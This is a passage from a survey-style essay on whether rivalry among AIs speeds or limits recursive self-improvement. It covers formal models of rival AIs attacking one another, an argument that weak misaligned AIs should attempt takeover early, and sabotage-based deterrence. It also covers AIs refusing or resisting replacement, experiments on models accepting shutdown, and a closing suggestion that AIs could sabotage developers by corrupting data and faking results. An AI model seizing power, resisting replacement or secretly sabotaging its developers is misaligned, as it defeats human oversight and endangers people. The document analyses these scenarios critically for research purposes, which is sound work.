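None of these contests measured whether the competitors became better at making further improvements. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that a system can produce better and better agents while its method of improving them stays the same. To check whether the method also improves, researchers could give early and late versions of a competitor the same computing power and see which builds the better successor. Cowsik's comparison of early and late generators is a small step toward such a test.

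The experiments are therefore good evidence that rivals can stay level while both improve a great deal, or while both cycle through the same strategies without improving overall. But they are poor evidence of how fast competing AI developers would improve, because people chose the contest, the training method and the computing power in every experiment. Real rivals could change all three, and could also try to win by damaging each other, which the experiments didn't allow except in games like Core War.

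## Attack, defence and deterrence between rival AIs

A follower that can't keep up with the leader could try to stop it by corrupting its training runs or destroying its data centres. The leader could do the same to the follower, and might be ready to attack sooner. If so, rivals would hold back a self-improving AI only until it was able to remove them.

### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat a conflict between two AIs as a race between the leader's attack and the follower's defence. They assume that both AIs act on their own, seek power and improve themselves whenever they can. They also assume that an attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence, and that a finished defence always holds.

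The attack time, AT, is how long an AI needs to plan and carry out an attack. The defence time, DT, is how long it needs to set up a defence. "Takeoff", used more narrowly here than elsewhere, is the period from an AI's creation until it is acting freely and can plan an attack or a defence. Takeoff could end well before superintelligence. Its length is TT. The lag, LT, is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.

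Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader's attack is ready at TT + AT, and the follower's defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader ends up dominant if its attack comes first. TT is on both sides, so it cancels, leaving

AT < LT + DT

| Days | Leader dominates | Both survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lag | 60 | 15 |
| Attack time | 6 | 30 |
| Defence time | 3 | 3 |
| Takeoff time, for each AI | 90 | 90 |
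| Leader's attack is ready | day 96 | day 120 |
| Follower's defence is ready | day 153 | day 108 |

The lags, attack times and defence times come from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, and the 90-day takeoff is only for illustration. When they let these three times vary randomly by a few days, the leader dominates almost always in the first case and 0.3% of the time in the second.

The condition favours the leader. If defending takes longer than attacking, the leader wins even with no lag. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the leader strikes before the follower finishes its takeoff, however quickly the follower could have defended itself.

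Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think both of these are fairly likely. Attackers have the advantage in hacking when neither side has invested much. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is a 99% chance that the defender has missed the one the attacker found. Defenders do better once they can find and fix nearly all the flaws.

Followers have also recently been months behind the leader, so they would have a chance only if an attack took months. It might well take that long. Hackers can break into a data centre in days, but permanently disabling a developer is much harder when it has backups, other data centres and a government that wants to protect it.

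An attack also ends the competition without ending self-improvement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that any surviving AI will eventually become superintelligent, with or without rivals.

### Why takeoff time drops out

In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, the speed of takeoff makes no difference, because the follower goes through the same takeoff and finishes as far behind the leader as it started. Most people expect speed to matter a great deal. Bostrom describes a project with a six-month lead whose AI needs nine months to reach the crossover, where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. It gets there three months before its rival reaches the crossover, which Bostrom thinks would give it a decisive strategic advantage.

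But takeoff time cancels only if every system's takeoff is equally long. If the leader's takes TT₁ and the follower's takes TT₂, the condition becomes

AT < LT + DT + (TT₂ − TT₁)

Suppose the follower in the first column of the table copies the leader's methods and finishes its takeoff in 30 days instead of 90. Its defence is ready on day 93, three days before the attack, and both survive. Now suppose the follower in the second column spends an extra 20 days making its AI safe. Its defence is ready on day 128, eight days too late.

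A generally fast takeoff can also protect a slow follower, because the follower has less time to fall further behind. If the second follower's takeoff always takes 20% longer than the leader's, it loses 2 days when the leader's takeoff lasts 10 days and 60 days when it lasts 300. With 12 days to spare, it survives only if the leader's takeoff is shorter than 60 days.

The other important assumption is that a finished defence always holds. A defence designed by a roughly human-level AI seems unlikely to stop a superintelligent one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest replacing this assumption with a rule from the economics of conflict, where each side's chance of winning depends on both sides' resources. In the simplest version, the leader's chance equals its share of the combined resources.

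Suppose strength is proportional to capability and the leader is six months ahead. If capability doubles every six months, the leader wins two times in three. On the r = 2 curve, the leader wins 88% of the time a month before the curve turns vertical, and almost always wins a day before. Under these assumptions, Bostrom is right that the shape of the takeoff matters.

### Whether an attack is worth the risk

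A leader that could win might still decide not to attack. Let W be the value it puts on winning, F the value of a failed attack and N the value of not attacking. If p is its estimate of the chance of success, it should attack when

p > (N − F) / (W − F)

If winning is worth 100, peace 10 and failure 0, the leader should attack whenever its chance of winning is above 10%. If its rival could retaliate and make failure worth −100, the threshold rises to 55%. If failure is no worse than peace, any chance of winning is enough to justify an attack.

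Losing trade is one possible penalty for a failed attack. But as Hall's example of widgets and doohickeys showed, the further ahead an AI is, the less it loses from a break in trade, so this penalty may be weakest for the AI most likely to win.

The follower could also attack first. Its attack is ready at LT + TT + AT and the leader's defence at TT + DT, so it succeeds if

LT + AT < DT

If the follower is 5 days behind the leader, both takeoffs last 90 days, and an attack then takes 10 days and a defence 30, the follower can attack on day 105, before the leader can defend itself on day 120. But the leader can attack on day 100. When takeoffs are equally long, the leader can always attack sooner by the length of the lag, so the follower gets its chance only if the leader holds back. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect leaders to attack and followers to defend.

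They expect fewer attacks if no AI knows whether it is the leader, since an AI that attacks and turns out to be behind has left itself undefended. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, knowing less about rivals usually made the race safer too.

Having more rivals also discourages the leader from attacking, because it has to beat all of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which followers are probably months behind and an attack probably takes days, so the leader has at least a 92% chance of beating one follower. If it had an independent 92% chance against each of five followers, it would beat them all only 66% of the time. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since a method that works against one rival may work against the others, but the leader would also have to divide its resources between several attacks.

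### Slowing a rival down, or making a deal

Besides attacking or defending, a leader could slow the follower down. It could introduce small errors into the follower's training code, hire its researchers or push for regulations that hurt the follower most. In the second column of the table, a delay of 13 days would be enough for the leader's attack to arrive first. Hacking could cause that delay quickly, while regulation could easily take longer than the lead lasts. The follower might use the same methods, but the leader has more resources and better AI, so a more realistic model would probably favour the leader further.

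The AIs could also bargain. Suppose the leader would win a fight 70% of the time, and the fight would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. On average, fighting gives the leader 56% of the original total and the follower 24%, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives the leader between 56% and 76%. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational opponents may still fight if each has private information and a reason to lie about it, or if they can't trust each other to keep a deal.

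Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would apply to AIs. If the follower gives up resources to avoid an attack, the leader becomes stronger and can still gain by attacking later.

AIs may have ways to build trust that people lack, such as inspecting each other's code or jointly designing another AI to enforce an agreement. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores the second option in a fictional scenario. Two misaligned AIs secretly gain influence over several countries' weapons, but give themselves only a 10% chance of taking over the world. They offer to leave Earth to a third AI, which is loyal to the United States, in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. The third AI accepts, even though its side would probably win a war, because it cares more about the destruction a war would cause.

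To enforce the deal, the three design a new AI that has to run on most of the world's AI chips. Manufacturing suitable chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI, and a "speed limit" on AI development later replaces the ban. In this story, rivalry slows self-improvement because it leads to a treaty instead of a fight.

Kokotajlo, who works on the project, finds the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. The enforcer is the weakest part of the plan, because aligning an AI is difficult, and even in the story the AIs aren't sure they have given it the goals they agreed on. Until somebody can align an AI reliably, AIs would have much the same trouble trusting one another as states do.

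### Acting early while still weak

An AI can have a reason to attack even when it isn't close to winning. The blogger titotal argues that an AI planning to take over the world can't simply wait until it is strong enough, because people will keep building other AIs with different goals, and one of them may win first.

titotal assumes that the AI must first defeat humanity and then beat every other AI, with each equally likely to win the final contest. If P is its chance of defeating humanity and N is the number of competing AIs, including itself, then

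chance of final success = P / N

Both P and N grow over time, and the outcome depends on which grows faster. The table starts with P at 1% and N at 1.

| Growth per year | Attack now | Wait 3 years | Wait 6 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P doubles, N grows by half | 1% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| P grows by half, N doubles | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The slower an AI improves, the sooner it should attack. An AI in the top row should keep improving until P stops rising, and then attack at once. An AI in the bottom row should attack immediately, although it will almost certainly fail. Raising P's starting value to 10% wouldn't change this, because only the growth rates affect whether waiting helps.

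Rivalry could then cut self-improvement short in several ways. The attacking AI would probably lose and never improve further, and its attempt would prompt people to tighten security and restrict new systems. An AI might also try to slow its competitors by sabotaging developers, or by staging an incident that frightens people into regulating AI. In one of titotal's examples, doing this after three years doubles the AI's overall chance of success to 2%, but after six years it is too late to help. If one AI came close to winning, the others might join forces with people to stop it, which would make getting ahead dangerous.

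This argument assumes that AIs would rather gamble everything than share. An AI with a 1% chance of taking over might do better by revealing its position and asking for a modest reward, provided it trusted people to keep the deal. titotal's equation also gives no value to surviving without winning. If takeoff lasts only a few months, the first AI may be powerful enough to win before many others exist. The argument is more convincing for a slow takeoff with many misaligned AIs, where it gives good reason to expect some failed attempts before a successful one.

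### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Governments could stop a self-improving AI without having one of their own. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy based on this. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that great powers would sabotage any project that seemed about to give a rival dominance, and that the threat of sabotage could persuade everyone to hold back.

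*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar standoff that could keep AI capabilities low, and suggests it may come about by default. Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and corrupted models, and escalate to destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

The clearest trigger is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", where AIs carry out AI research entirely on their own. Hendrycks and Khoja give two reasons for a rival to fear it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). The country running the recursion might get weapons that overcome nuclear deterrence, or it might lose control of an AI that then threatens everyone. They also argue that sabotage is feasible, since large data centres are hard to hide or bury, security at most labs is lax, and protecting everything would slow the project. If threats of sabotage worked, they would limit self-improvement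 directly, whereas in the Lag-Attack-Defence model only the loser has to stop.

A state that needs two months to detect a recursion and one month to prepare an attack can stop a six-month takeoff, but not one that takes three weeks. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers it plausible that a recursion would be too quick to detect and stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would take months or years in most projections, and that states could agree on earlier triggers if it turned out to be faster.

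### Whether the threats would work

States would also have to know what their rivals were doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold warns that a government could miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM would at least encourage inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because governments would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

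Even with good information, a country may not know when to act against a rival. The rival could automate a little more of its research each month without taking a step that seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Small acts of sabotage could also show where the limits are. This is a good reply to those who demand a precise red line, but a gradual increase in automation is harder to notice than a blackout.

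Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers can restore an earlier version of a corrupted model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects without stopping either. Researchers at RAND also object that a government gains little by giving up its project to avoid losing it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats are useful even if they only make developers spend time and money on protection or choose less dangerous methods.

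A delay still limits self-improvement if both sides lose the same amount of time, because both progress more slowly even though their relative positions stay the same.

The saboteur also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They also doubt that superintelligence would necessarily bring dominance, since China might stay close behind or steal an American model. A reader counted such theft as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap in capability.

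Copying reduces the need for force, because a country that expects to catch up within months has little reason to bomb a rival's data centres. The most dangerous rival may be one with no hope of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja give Russia as an example, as does Delaney in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM will happen by breaking it into three steps:

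| Step | Delaney's probability |
| --- | --- |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

The second step already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of a delay that long is the product of the first two estimates, 42%. Multiplying all three gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months, but it is actually the chance that the United States also backs down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest that sabotage is more likely to slow the leader for a while than to bring about a lasting settlement.

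Critics of MAIM have proposed alternatives with different effects on self-improvement. Abecassis would set limits much earlier, on the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would prevent recursive self-improvement from starting, but it would also delay other benefits of AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict through resilience, without disrupting American progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A country confident that it could withstand a rival's superintelligence would have less reason to attack the project building it, and the rival's AI could go on improving.

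## Whether an AI would refuse to build a stronger successor

An AI's most dangerous rival could be a successor it builds itself. A more capable successor with different goals could take its maker's resources or switch its maker off, much as people fear AI could do to them. An AI that understood this might decide not to build one, even if no other developer or country tried to stop it.

### A paperclip maker that avoids power

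The economist Joshua Gans built the first formal model of this choice in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017; published in *AI & Society* in 2026). He starts from Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which takes over the world to get the materials.

The model is set in what economists call a jungle economy, where a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one at no cost. People's strength ranges from 0 to 1, and a person of strength s owns f(s) resources. The paperclip AI starts with no strength and no resources. If it raises its strength to y, at a cost of c(y), it can take everything that belongs to people weaker than y. It is then left with

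resources = (total owned by people weaker than y) − c(y)

The AI keeps getting stronger as long as a little more strength brings in more than it costs. Suppose everyone owns the same amount, so f(s) = 1, and the cost is c(y) = y²/4. Extra strength then never costs more than half of what it brings in, so the AI reaches strength 1, takes everything and has three-quarters left after its costs. If c(y) = y² instead, it stops at 1/2, and the stronger half of humanity keeps its property.

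In the argument so far, the AI gains strength on its own. Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in accumulating it. The paperclip AI would have to switch on a specialist whose goal is power itself. That specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and take everything it has, leaving it unable to make any paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore never switches the specialist on, and instead makes a few paperclips with materials it gets by trading with people.

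The paperclip AI still switches on research AIs, such as one that works out how to make paperclips from wood. In the model, these research AIs can't seize resources, and they too would have reason not to create a power-seeking AI. Gans's argument therefore allows a lot of self-improvement, as long as it doesn't produce anything that could overpower its maker. In practice, it would be hard to separate research AIs from AIs that can seize power, because an AI that is very good at research could probably also find ways to take resources.

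The result depends heavily on the assumption that self-improvement requires separate AIs. If the paperclip AI can change itself and stay committed to paperclips, it doesn't need a specialist, and it takes over the world after all. Gans says his paper can't settle whether this is possible. He also considers a specialist whose goal is to hand over whatever it seizes to its maker. It would have to switch itself off when it finished, but it would have a reason not to if it thought its maker might need it again. This makes some conflict likely, but it doesn't show that the maker would end up with nothing.

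That difference matters because the paperclip AI might accept a small chance of success. In a blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, Gans writes that the AI has to be "100 percent certain" it can keep control. But this AI cares only about the number of paperclips. If it can make a billion alone and a loyal successor would make a trillion, it should build the successor whenever the chance of loyalty is above one in a thousand. In the model, it refuses only because that chance is zero.

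### Why a copied goal may not produce a loyal successor

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues more broadly in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, because a successor would threaten them in the same way that advanced AI threatens people. His argument does not assume that self-improvement requires specialists.

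Giving a successor the same goal may not make it loyal, because an AI's goal may refer to the AI itself. Training usually rewards an AI for what it does, since rewarding it for every paperclip that anyone makes would teach it very little. The AI may therefore learn to want to make paperclips itself, rather than to want more paperclips to exist. A successor with the same goal would also want to make them itself, and the two would compete for steel. *How to Count AIs* (2026) raises the same possibility for today's AI agents, each of which might want to be the one that pleases users.

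The AI could try to avoid this by connecting both systems to a single reward, so that a paperclip made by either counts for both. This may not work, because an AI doesn't necessarily want what its training rewarded. In Salib's example, an AI that learned to make paperclips by bending metal comes to value bending for its own sake. Its successor trains on the same reward, discovers that casting is more efficient, and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI sees this as a waste of metal that could be bent.

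Researchers have seen simple versions of this. One AI was trained in a world with fewer keys than chests, where it got a reward for each chest it opened. In a new world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

To pass on its real goal, the first AI would have to find it, but learned goals are scattered across billions of parameters, and nobody yet knows how to pick one out and install it in another network. Rewriting itself doesn't solve the problem either. Salib points out in a reply to readers on the Alignment Forum that an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones, so it wouldn't go back to its earlier version. The original could instead test a modified copy in isolation before releasing it, much as developers test new models, but a disloyal copy would have good reason to behave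 well until it was released.

### Three abilities in six possible orders

According to Salib, an AI's decision depends on whether it can improve itself, whether it can see the risk in doing so, and whether it can align the improved version with its own goals. These abilities could appear in six orders.

| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Salib's first estimate of danger to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
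| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then waits until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can improve and align | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve and align | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
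| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects the third order because most people can understand why a more capable AI with different goals might be dangerous, but few can advance the state of AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He also argues that an AI can't deliberately improve itself without knowing that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them in unexpected ways, which is most of what it needs to know to see the risk. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

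Salib thinks it would usually be good news if one of the other orders were likely. For example, if AIs learned to align successors before they could improve themselves, that would probably mean alignment was easy, and people would soon solve it too. But a method for giving a successor chosen goals works for whoever uses it, so an AI could use it to pass on goals that are bad for people.

An AI may also see the risk without caring about it. GPT-4 could already explain the argument in 2023, but that doesn't mean it would have acted on it. An AI might even do excellent research without any idea of its own goals. Salib considers such tools a serious danger, but his argument doesn't cover them because they have no goals to protect.

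### Safer improvements and worthwhile gambles

An AI can run on faster chips without retraining. Salib accepts that this is relatively safe, although he thinks that a mind running at very high speed could develop new priorities and that people might notice an AI trying to build a chip factory. In Hoffman's model, with both exponents at 1/2, an AI that improved only its hardware would progress linearly instead of exponentially, as would an AI that stopped buying chips. But if the exponent on hardware were 1 or more, buying chips at a fixed price would be enough for exponential or faster growth.

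Running exact copies of itself is another way for an AI to get more done without new training. Salib objects that copies with self-referring goals would compete, and that large groups often act in ways their members don't want. The AI could reduce both dangers by making copies that shut down after each task. Thousands of these temporary copies could then work on alignment, which might make the pause much shorter than Salib expects. An AI can also rewrite the tools and instructions around its network without changing the network, as the agents in the Red Queen Gödel Machine experiment did. Ord expects the gains from this to run out fairly soon, but an AI could get them before it had to put its goals at risk.

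An AI with a simple goal might also find it easier than one with complicated values to build a loyal successor. The paperclip examples show that even a simple goal can go wrong in training, but the AI might build its successor by some other method. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI produced by today's training methods might work out how to build one that is much easier to understand. It concludes that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. If simple goals are easier to pass on, caution would hold back the wrong AIs, because one with values as complicated as ours would hesitate to build a successor while one that wanted only paperclips would go ahead.

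An AI also doesn't have to care about its own survival. Salib allows that it might gladly accept replacement by a successor that fully shared its goals. Its choice then depends on how much it would achieve by staying as it is. The rule for deciding whether to attack a rival applies here too, with a loyal successor in place of victory and a disloyal one in place of defeat. If a loyal successor is worth 100 and a disloyal one nothing, an AI that gets 10 by staying as it is needs at least a 10% chance of loyalty. If its developer plans to replace it within months, or a rival AI is about to overtake it, staying as it is might be worth only 1, and a 1% chance is enough. The threat from its own successor gives an AI a reason not to improve, but strong competition from others can easily outweigh that reason. An AI with no rivals and a secure future has the most to lose by taking the risk.

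### What models do in 2026

Salib first posted the paper in May 2023, when models weren't yet very good at AI research. They now do a growing share of it, and progress shows no sign of levelling off near human ability.

The three abilities seem to be arriving in Salib's order, since models could explain the risk before they could do much of the research, and nobody has solved alignment. Progress continues anyway because people decide whether to train the next model. This doesn't refute Salib's prediction, which was about what AIs would do if the choice were theirs. But the prediction is a poor guide to the pace of AI progress while people still make that choice.

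A future plateau wouldn't confirm the prediction either, because progress could slow for other reasons. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that the feedback from AI into AI research is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

Models help build other models when someone asks. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes how, as an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train the largest language model it could. The AI did so from that single general request, and when he asked for a better version, it tested various improvements. However, the new model was far weaker than the AI that made it, so it was no threat.

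In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked models about stronger successors. They trained separate versions of five open-weight models to hold different views of what "I" refers to. For example, one version of each model learned that it was its weights, and another that it was its goal. The training text contained no wishes, plans or value judgments.

The researchers then presented several hypothetical scenarios. In one, a maintainer wanted to shut the model down and replace it with either an identical system or an unrelated one. In another, the model had built a much more capable successor and was about to retire, with a backup kept. It could train the successor as its own continuation, as a separate system that obeyed the old model first, or as a separate system that followed the human operator. The table gives averages over the five models.

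| What "I" refers to | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Makes the successor its continuation | Makes the successor follow the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added training | 47% | 58% | 4% | 96% |
| Weights | 74% | 18% | 11% | 85% |
| Model family | 74% | 28% | 48% | 43% |
| Goal | 95% | 52% | 44% | 46% |
| Preferences | 84% | 13% | 43% | 41% |
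| The running process | 11% | 5% | 10% | 86% |

Without added training on what "I" means, the models almost always handed the successor to the operator, and they accepted an unrelated replacement more often than not. This is some evidence against a strong default fear of successors, but a fairly small amount of that training changed the behavior. Models that identified with their goal nearly always accepted an identical replacement, which makes sense if they cared more about the goal continuing than about their own survival.

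The experiment didn't test Salib's main prediction, because the models couldn't refuse to build the successor. They could also choose how to configure it, which largely solved the alignment problem for them and would give an AI little reason to hold back. Hao and Ho also caution that the choices were hypothetical, and they trained each version only once.

Their results point to a different danger, that an AI might build a stronger successor and try to keep it loyal to itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) quotes an example from the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which an AI called Agent-4 recognises that it has its own alignment problem and responds by researching how to align its successor, Agent-5, to itself.

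### Whether AIs could hold back together

An AI that would rather not improve itself might do so anyway if it expected other AIs to. Conitzer uses a simple two-player game to show when this happens. He has companies or countries in mind, but the players could also be AIs. Each player gains 1 from improving itself, and each player's self-improvement does expected damage r to both.

If the damage adds up, a player who improves gains 1 and loses r, whatever the other does. When r is between 1/2 and 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players improve even though both would be better off if neither did. When r is above 1, neither improves.

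But a second process may add no further risk, because self-improvement may be either always disastrous or always safe. In that case, if r is above 1, each player prefers to do what the other does, whether that is holding back or improving. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either could catch a hare alone. Each cell of the table lists your payoff first.

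| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma (r = 3/4, damage adds up) | Stag hunt (r = 3/2, damage doesn't add up) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only you improve | 1/4, −3/4 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| Only the other improves | −3/4, 1/4 | −3/2, −1/2 |
| Both improve | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −1/2 |

Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. For example, if a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a stag hunt when r is between 1 and 2.

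Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is lighting candles anyway, the other might as well do the same, since a flammable house will burn down either way. But if neither lights any, neither has a reason to start. Habit could keep both lighting candles, and Conitzer suspects AI developers are in a similar position because they are used to pushing ahead.

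Salib also thinks AI development may be a stag hunt, which would make cooperation easier, though still difficult. He argues that AIs could cooperate better than people because they might be able to read each other's code. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which is enough to make cooperation stable in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a single comment to one copy's code would end the cooperation.

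A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) show in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that two FairBots always cooperate, given enough time to search for proofs. They don't wait for each other forever because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then it can prove the statement itself.

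If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so each would cooperate and the statement would be true. The formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates. The two don't need the same code, and no program can trick a FairBot into cooperating without cooperating itself. If "cooperate" means "don't improve", two AIs built like this would both choose not to improve.

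In practice, analysing code was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament where programs could read one another that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). Language models are better at analysing code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs and asked whether each would keep cooperating for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 84% of the time even after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code.

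They also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, with instructions to be cooperative, deceptive or simply self-interested. Each copy could read its opponent's previous program. The researchers then used the scores to simulate which type would spread through a population. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of either cooperators or deceivers could last. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the self-interested type replaced both. Being able to read an opponent's code doesn't guarantee cooperation, even with only two players and nothing hidden.

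An AI's goals are much harder to read than a short program, as Salib acknowledges. The AIs in his argument refuse to improve themselves because they can't tell what goals a successor would have. But if they learned to read one another's goals well enough to trust each other, they could probably check a successor's goals too, and would no longer need to refuse. They might do better to check something simpler, such as whether anyone is conducting a large training run. Exact copies of one AI could cooperate without checking one another, since each can expect the others to make the same decision, but rival companies' models aren't exact copies.

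Salib adds that cooperation should be easier at first because few AIs will be able to improve themselves, and the first will be alone. But the leading American companies are only months apart, so several models could gain this ability at nearly the same time.

### If people carry on anyway

Even if all existing AIs agreed not to build stronger successors, people could still build new AIs. A developer could retrain a model that refused to help, or try others until one agreed. The more AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one will help. If each new model had a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others, a developer that tried 20 would have an 88% chance of finding one that would. Its successors might be willing too, since the developer would have a strong reason to train them that way.

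Salib also considers whether AIs could stop people from building stronger systems. They could corrupt training data, add bugs to code, damage hardware or fake results so that researchers pursue methods that don't work. They would have a motive that people lack, because developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. He suggests that this sabotage might save people from building a superintelligence that destroys them.

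AIs able to sabotage work on their successors would already be deceiving their developers and escaping control, which is dangerous in itself. They would also have to sabotage every capable developer, since any they missed could pull ahead. And if the sabotage looked like poor research, developers might conclude that their models weren't good enough and try harder to build better ones.
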